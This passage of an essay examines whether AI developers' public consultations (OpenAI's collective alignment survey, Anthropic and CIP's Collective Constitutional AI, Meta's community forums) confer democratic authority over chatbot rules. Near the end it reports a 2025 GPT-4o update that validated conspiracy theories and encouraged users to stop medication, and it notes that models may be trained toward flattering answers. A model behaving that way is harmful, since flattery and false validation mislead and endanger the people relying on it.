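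Participants in a deliberative poll have fairly equal standing, because moderators give everyone a chance to speak and each person fills in one questionnaire. Confident speakers may still have more influence than shy ones. Everyone else has at most an equal chance of being selected, and with a sample of 523 that chance is even smaller than in an ordinary national poll. Defenders of selection by lot would accept such a chance as equal standing, but they usually have in mind citizens who hold office and make laws.

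Deliberative polling contributes most to public reasoning, but participants still don't have to reconcile their opinions. The three blocs that disagreed about taxes, services and the budget could spend a weekend in discussion and still produce three majorities that no budget can satisfy. The participants in Dallas discussed the cost of some proposals, but they rated all 47 separately. Asking participants to rank proposals, as organizers did in Ulaanbaatar, addresses part of this problem. For people who didn't take part, Habermas's two stages of public debate and parliamentary decision still have to follow.

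Deliberative polling depends almost entirely on outside institutions for accountability. Participants go home when the weekend ends, and nobody can question them later about a policy that failed. The organizers can answer for the balance of the briefing, and Mongolia's committee has to report to parliament, but neither answers for what the government does next. In the mid-2000s, officials in Zeguo, a Chinese township of about 120,000 people, carried out the recommendations of a deliberative poll on public works, and they later extended the method to the yearly budget. Most observers consider it a success. But if the officials had ignored the recommendations, residents could not have removed them in a competitive election.

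## What AI developers may claim when they cite public opinion

People who use a chatbot can't vote out the company that makes it, but that company decides how its model handles requests for campaign speeches, medical advice or erotic fiction. It may write these decisions into model behavior rules. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Both have asked members of the public what such rules should require, and Meta has asked groups assembled with Stanford University about chatbots.

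Anthropic argues in a policy memo that public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design and help developers adapt models to particular communities. Developers can get these benefits even if the people they consult have no authority. But developers also describe these consultations as democratic, and whether that is fair depends on what the participants did and how the companies used their answers.

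### Ranking responses for OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their answers in their own language. OpenAI showed each of them 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four responses by preference and gave their reasons.

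Participants ranked responses but did not review the Model Spec itself. To test whether they agreed with it, OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

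The 80 percent figure compares participants' rankings of responses with a model's rankings, so it does not show that 80 percent of people approve of OpenAI's rules. If OpenAI compared the four responses to each prompt in pairs, as researchers often do, random rankings would have agreed with the model's half the time. The model was also trained on human preference data, which may have moved its rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI acknowledges this influence and adds that a different model might interpret the Spec differently.

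OpenAI then looked for changes that would bring the Spec closer to participants' views. In one method, a reasoning model proposed new wording and kept the proposals that increased agreement with the rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked those changes against participants' written reasons. For instance, the researcher noticed that participants would want models to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

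Internal reviewers weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks the survey could not show, such as large-scale manipulation. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news item on a site that offers access to AI models, summarizes the results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because campaigns could use it to target individuals on a large scale. Participants supported erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI deferred a decision on it.

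OpenAI had good reason to be careful with these rankings. In *Beyond Personhood*, Jessica Dai (2024), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warns against turning many people's personal preferences into a general rule, because those preferences need not reflect the outcome people want for everyone. A woman might like a chatbot to write a different message to each of her neighbors about a school board election, but be appalled to learn that every campaign in the country could do the same with millions of voters. The survey asked participants only about the first kind of case. OpenAI concedes that they judged responses in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

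This limitation applies to the changes OpenAI accepted as much as to those it refused. If a preference for one response is weak evidence for a rule that permits tailored political messages, it is also weak evidence for a rule that permits political messages to a broad audience. The company may have had other reasons for treating the two differently, but then those reasons explain much of its decision.

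OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists "democratic inputs" among the sources of public feedback behind earlier changes to the Spec. The company says it is investing in collective alignment, but describes no new survey. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

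Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) had earlier asked people about the rules themselves. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults to match the U.S. population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not match it by race because the survey company's tools did not allow it.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the project, adds that people could take part only if they had recently discussed generative AI with family or friends and read news about it. In pilots without this screening, confused participants had submitted statements unrelated to AI. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening would not distort the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42 percent had not, and many who had may never have discussed it. The screening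 therefore left out people who know little about AI, even though it affects them too.

Participants learned at the start that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot. They voted "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." After 30 votes, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and suggestions that could not be implemented through new principles. One of the removed statements would have had the AI report illegal activity.

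The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. They then gave each statement a score, which they called group-aware consensus:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Multiplying the two groups' levels of support keeps a large group from outvoting a small one. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. A statement supported by 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other would have scored 0.72 and just missed, while one supported by 86 percent of both groups would have scored 0.74 and passed.

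Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length so that training would work and the results would be comparable. They did not choose the cutoff because they thought it showed enough public support. Matching the length makes sense for an experiment, but it means that whether a statement was included depended partly on how many ideas Anthropic's employees had put in an earlier document.

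No participant voted on the finished constitution, and few can have seen most of the statements. The participants cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements, an average of at most about 139 votes per statement, so around six in seven participants never voted on the average statement. This is a sensible way to collect opinions about a long list, but not to ratify a constitution.

The researchers also had to merge and reword the statements. In Anthropic's example, three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle, which includes the instruction to "choose the response that least encourages racism or sexism." People had voted on a prohibition, "The AI should not say racist things," but the principle compares responses, so a mildly racist response could be chosen over a worse one. Someone who agreed with one of the three statements might also have disagreed with another.

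In Constitutional AI, the training method Anthropic used, a model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. Its choices then guide the training of the final model. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine areas tested and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

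These are good results, though the researchers did not directly test whether either model followed its principles. Both models were experiments, and the model Anthropic sold at the time, Claude, relied on a constitution that Anthropic's employees had put together. Anthropic later said, in its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, that it had added a principle from this project to Claude's constitution, on respect for disability rights.

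### Meta's forums

Meta gave its participants more opportunity to think. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the company's community forums as deliberative polls. In the first large forum, in December 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries considered bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. In October 2023, a forum of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. Most accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to an AI.

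If Meta cited the forum in support of a humanlike chatbot that didn't tell users it was a chatbot, the company would misrepresent the participants, even if it quoted the percentage correctly, because their support depended on users being told. Discussion can bring out conditions like this, whereas people who rank four ready-made responses can mention them only in their comments.

Meta treated the forums as advice and made the final decisions about its products itself. To show that a forum had influenced a product, Meta would have to identify a particular rule and explain how the discussion changed it.

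### How the exercises compare with a democratic decision

Anthropic and CIP came closest to authorization, because their participants knew their votes would help produce rules for a model. But they could not know how many votes a statement needed, because the researchers set that number later. OpenAI's participants only ranked responses, and OpenAI could reject any resulting change in an internal review. Neither company gave participants the power to put a rule into effect.

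None of the samples gave everyone affected an equal say. OpenAI drew about a third of its participants from the United States, where about 4 percent of the world's people live, and excluded anyone who couldn't read English. The constitution project consulted only Americans. Meta's 2023 forum covered only four countries. A survey can be informative without including everyone, but people outside these samples could reasonably ask why a chatbot should treat them according to other people's answers.

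The exercises differ most in public reasoning. OpenAI collected written reasons from people who never met. In the constitution project, participants could see and vote on one another's statements but couldn't reply. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might have produced a more reflective result. Participants in Meta's forums did discuss, but only among themselves.

The researchers built the public constitution in a way that left out disagreement. They excluded one statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because the two groups did not agree on them. The remaining principles are easier to accept, but people need a fair procedure most when they can't agree. The constitution also left the model to settle conflicts between its principles, much as someone else had to reconcile the three popular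 majorities on taxes, services and the budget.

All three companies kept control of the results, so they remain answerable for them. Customers can leave, journalists can criticize, and courts can enforce the law. But participants had no special power to question or reverse what a company did with their answers.

### Does a company need democratic authority?

If chatbots are products in the same sense as furniture, a developer doesn't need the public's authorization to choose how they behave, and the shortcomings of these surveys hardly matter. A furniture company can design a chair without holding a vote. Customers who dislike the chair can buy another, and the law protects them if it collapses.

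The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes an objection of this kind in *Against "Democratizing AI"*. He argues that calls for broad participation in AI are weakly grounded because they don't answer a real demand for legitimation. Participation also takes time and money, and it can duplicate the work of existing institutions. Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of those institutions, such as the agencies that carry out the law, than involve more people in more decisions about AI.

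The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that computer systems give power to the people who design and run them. An AI company can, for example, have its model decline to answer questions about an election. Lazar thinks that if a company's system shapes what many people can say and what information reaches them, the company must be able to justify that power to them. Good intentions aren't enough, because it also matters how the company uses its power and whether it has the right to hold it.

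The disagreement partly depends on how easily people can avoid a company's rules. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI distinguishes defaults, which users or developers can override, from hard rules, which they can't. If a model's jokes annoy someone, she can tell it to stop. She can't remove a hard rule, although she may be able to switch to another company's model, which helps less if the main developers have similar rules. OpenAI expects AI to become a foundational technology, comparable to basic internet infrastructure, which makes the comparison with chairs less convincing.

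Some rules also affect people who never chose the product. If a model writes political messages tailored to individual voters, those voters can't protect themselves by canceling a subscription. Lazar's demand is strong in a case like this, but Himmelreich's objection is strong for the thousands of small choices a developer has to make about tone and format, since a public vote on each would be absurd.

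Even where power needs a justification, it need not come from a survey run by the company. A legislature could decide which kinds of political targeting to permit and require every developer to comply. That would address much of Lazar's concern and fit Himmelreich's preference for existing institutions. If Himmelreich is right that a company needs no democratic authority for a certain choice, the company can defend it as a product decision, but it can't honestly strengthen that defense by adding that the public approved.

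Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should not train AI to follow aggregated preferences, because people often reward answers that flatter them or confirm their mistakes. They propose a minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. Models could adapt to different values only if they met that standard, so a preference for comforting lies would not count, even if it were popular.

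This is sensible advice about what makes a model good, but it does not establish who may impose the standard. Estlund's question of what makes someone boss still applies. Kazeev and Phan say the standard reflects what people aspire to when they think about the AI they actually want. That is partly a claim about public opinion, and a deliberative poll would be a good way to test it. If people who had studied the issue still preferred flattery, a developer could reject their preference, but would have to defend the decision as its own.

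### What a developer would have to show

A company that has consulted the public might describe the results in several ways, and some descriptions need far more support than others.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "Respondents preferred this" | People compared this option with others, and the company accurately reports who they were and what they saw |
| "We changed this rule because of them" | The rule changed, and it would not have changed in the same way without their answers |
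| "The public approved this" | The public, or a body with authority to act for it, could accept or refuse the rule and accepted it |

OpenAI can truthfully say that its participants' rankings of responses agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of a model applying the Spec. It can't say that participants preferred the Spec to some other set of rules, because it didn't show them any rules to compare.

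The claim also becomes false if a company changes "respondents" to "people" without a sample that supports the change. OpenAI says that its participants were a small group relative to the world's population and that its entry criteria introduced selection bias. Huang and colleagues say that they wanted to avoid presenting their participants' input as the will of the U.S. public. Press releases and headlines usually omit these qualifications, so a careful company would put them in the same sentence as the percentage.

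Saying that a rule changed "because of" respondents is a causal claim. OpenAI's reviewers considered public preferences alongside changes already in progress, so some of the adopted wording might have been adopted without the survey. The company could support such a claim by publishing dated copies of the old text, the proposal based on the survey, and the final text. Readers could then see whether the survey came before the change and how much of the proposal was adopted.

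The claims a company can make also depend on the kind of change it made. OpenAI distinguishes changes to its principles from clarifications, where participants wanted something the existing principles already supported. If the survey led to such a clarification, the company can say that participants showed it where the text was unclear, but saying that they changed its policy on political content would be an exaggeration. Anthropic's principle on disability rights is a better example of public influence, because the company added it to its constitution and named the research it came from.

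Changing a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will behave differently. OpenAI says that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training takes time to catch up. A developer that says the public changed how its model behaves should therefore test the model before and after the rule change. Huang and colleagues compared two models, so they have better evidence on this point than a revised document could provide.

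In a post announcing the constitution project, CIP wrote that members of the public had "intentionally directed the behavior" of a language model. "Intentionally" is fair, since participants knew that their votes would help make rules, but "directed" overstates their role. They influenced the principles, while the researchers decided which statements counted, how to combine them and how to train the model.

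None of the exercises supports the claim that the public approved a rule. Anthropic could say at most that the principles in its public constitution came from statements with wide support among the participants who voted on them. Adding participants would make a survey's estimates more precise, but a survey that asks people to rank responses would not include a vote on a rule, even with a million participants.

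A developer could mislead people without making this claim outright. Suppose one user complains that a company's chatbot writes political speeches, and another complains that it won't tailor them to individual voters. The company tells the first user that the public wanted such speeches and the second that tailored ones are dangerous. Both replies may be true, but participants supported tailored content too, so public support alone did not settle either question. The company made both decisions, and an honest answer to either user would include its reasons for them.

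### Announcing the rule before the survey

A developer could make a stronger claim by committing, before it saw any answers, to act on certain results. It might announce that it would adopt any change supported by 60 percent of participants overall and by a majority in at least 15 of 19 countries. It would also have to list its exceptions beforehand, such as changes that break the law or help people make weapons, because the commitment would mean little if it could add exceptions afterwards.

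Dai explains why such a rule would matter. People who lose an election may still have consented to majority vote, so they can accept the procedure while disliking the result. Participants who know the rule can likewise understand how their answers will be used. This is a start toward authorization, but only for the people who take part. Everyone else would be in the same position as citizens whose parliament let 1,000 strangers choose a law.

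A rule based on countries would need far larger samples than OpenAI's. If a third of its 1,000 participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries had about 37 participants each on average. Even in a simple random sample, 37 people give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so a result of 55 percent in Kenya or Chile would be weak evidence of a majority there.

A company may also have good reasons not to bind itself. Participants could support a rule that later proves dangerous, and OpenAI's reviewers worried about risks that individual rankings could not reveal. The company could instead promise to adopt a winning proposal unless it published a specific reason against it within a set time. The company would still make the final decision, but it would be harder for it to quietly ignore an unwelcome answer.

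### Asking participants about the final text

The easiest improvement would be for OpenAI to go back to the same participants, show them the old rule and the proposed one with examples of what each would allow, and ask which they preferred. This would catch mistakes in interpretation. A participant who had ranked a campaign speech highly might learn that the new rule also covered speeches she found repellent, and change her mind.

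Anthropic and CIP could have done the same with their rewritten principles. They could also have asked participants to accept or reject the constitution as a whole, which would have forced them to consider how the principles fit together. But a single yes or no on a document with 95 ideas would hide many disagreements, and participants would need to know what would happen if they rejected it. If the alternative was the constitution Anthropic's employees had written, a yes would show that participants preferred the new one, but not that they liked all of it.

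If participants approved the rule in a final vote, a developer could say so, which would be a gain. The developer still couldn't say that the public had approved it, because most of the public would never have seen the text.

### Giving reasons for a refusal

OpenAI has partly done this by saying that it refused tailored political content because of the risk of mass targeting. Critics could then challenge that reason instead of only complaining that the company hadn't listened. They could ask whether a ban prevents such targeting when campaigns can use other models, or whether it mainly hurts small groups that can't afford consultants.

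Giving reasons is also useful at earlier stages, where fewer people look for them. Moderators removed about three-quarters of the statements that participants contributed to the constitution project. Many were duplicates or nonsense, but rejecting others required judgment, such as one that would have restricted AI for people with criminal records. Anthropic published examples of rejected statements and a long account of its choices, which it said reasonable people could disagree with. It also doubted whether removing duplicates had been right, since keeping them might have better preserved the majority's views.

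This kind of openness lets outsiders check a company's reasoning and shows which decisions the public did not make. But a company that publishes a poor reason faces no penalty beyond criticism, and nobody can force it to reconsider.

### Complaints after release

A survey takes place before most people have seen a rule in action. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to argue for a permanent complaints system. Users could easily show the problem in a funny or alarming post, so reports of it spread quickly on social media. A failure that affects only a few users, or is hard to show in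 a screenshot, might go unnoticed.

Dai and colleagues propose that people report bad experiences with a particular system, and that someone combine the reports, look for patterns and act on them. The United States already monitors vaccines in a similar way. Reports to its vaccine database helped researchers establish that the raised risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men. By contrast, a federal agency that collects complaints about banks sends each one to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from such patterns.

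They also give a democratic argument for complaints systems. Consent of the governed has to continue for as long as someone governs, and people must be able to withdraw it. A survey done before a model's release gives them no way to withdraw consent. A complaints system at least lets them object to what the model actually does, including in situations nobody thought to put in the survey.

Being able to complain gives users much less power than being able to withdraw consent. A developer that runs its own reporting system can define problems narrowly or ignore the reports, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. It could make the system more demanding by publishing a threshold in advance, such as a rate of reports about dangerous medical advice that would force it to suspend an update. Users would then have some power to reverse a decision, though the company would still have set the threshold.

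Like letters to officials, complaints will probably come disproportionately from people with time, confidence and good English. A company should therefore treat the number of complaints as a reason to investigate, and also use a survey to find out how many people share the problem.

### A decision the company cannot overrule

All of these additions leave the company in charge. An outside body with power over the rules would change that if it could see the relevant evidence and the company had to obey it. A body that can only collect and publicize reports has some influence. Drivers for ride-hailing companies have used a project called FairFare to pool information about their pay. Dai and colleagues report that the results helped the drivers organize and led to legislation, but the project itself couldn't raise anyone's pay.

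Meta gives outsiders some power over its decisions through its Oversight Board, which can order the company to restore or remove individual posts but can only advise on general policy. A similar board for chatbots might hear users' appeals against refusals, or decide whether a developer had followed the rule it announced before a survey. This would make the developer more accountable, but it would not show that the public had authorized the board, especially if the company chose the first members and paid for their work.

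The developer could fill the board by lot instead. Ordinary users might find such a board easier to trust, but Lafont's objection to giving mini-publics the power to decide would apply to it. Landemore and Guerrero would be more sympathetic, though the citizens in their proposals would govern through public institutions. The company running the lottery would also decide who was in the draw and what the board could discuss.

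An elected legislature could avoid much of this by creating the body itself. The law would specify which rules the body may change, what evidence developers must give it, and who can appeal. The body's decisions would then have authority for the same reason as other decisions made under the law, and surveys could inform them without being the source of that authority. Developers could still make ordinary design choices without asking anyone.

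The law would have to limit the body as well. Kazeev and Phan note that some governments require AI models to endorse particular claims, and such an order wouldn't be democratic just because it came from outside the company. The people subject to the body's decisions would need to be able to criticize it, challenge it in court and remove the politicians responsible for it. Where people can do this, their parliament could give a regulator power over the rules that apply in that country, and voters could later take that power back. No parliament could do the same for all 19 countries in OpenAI's survey.
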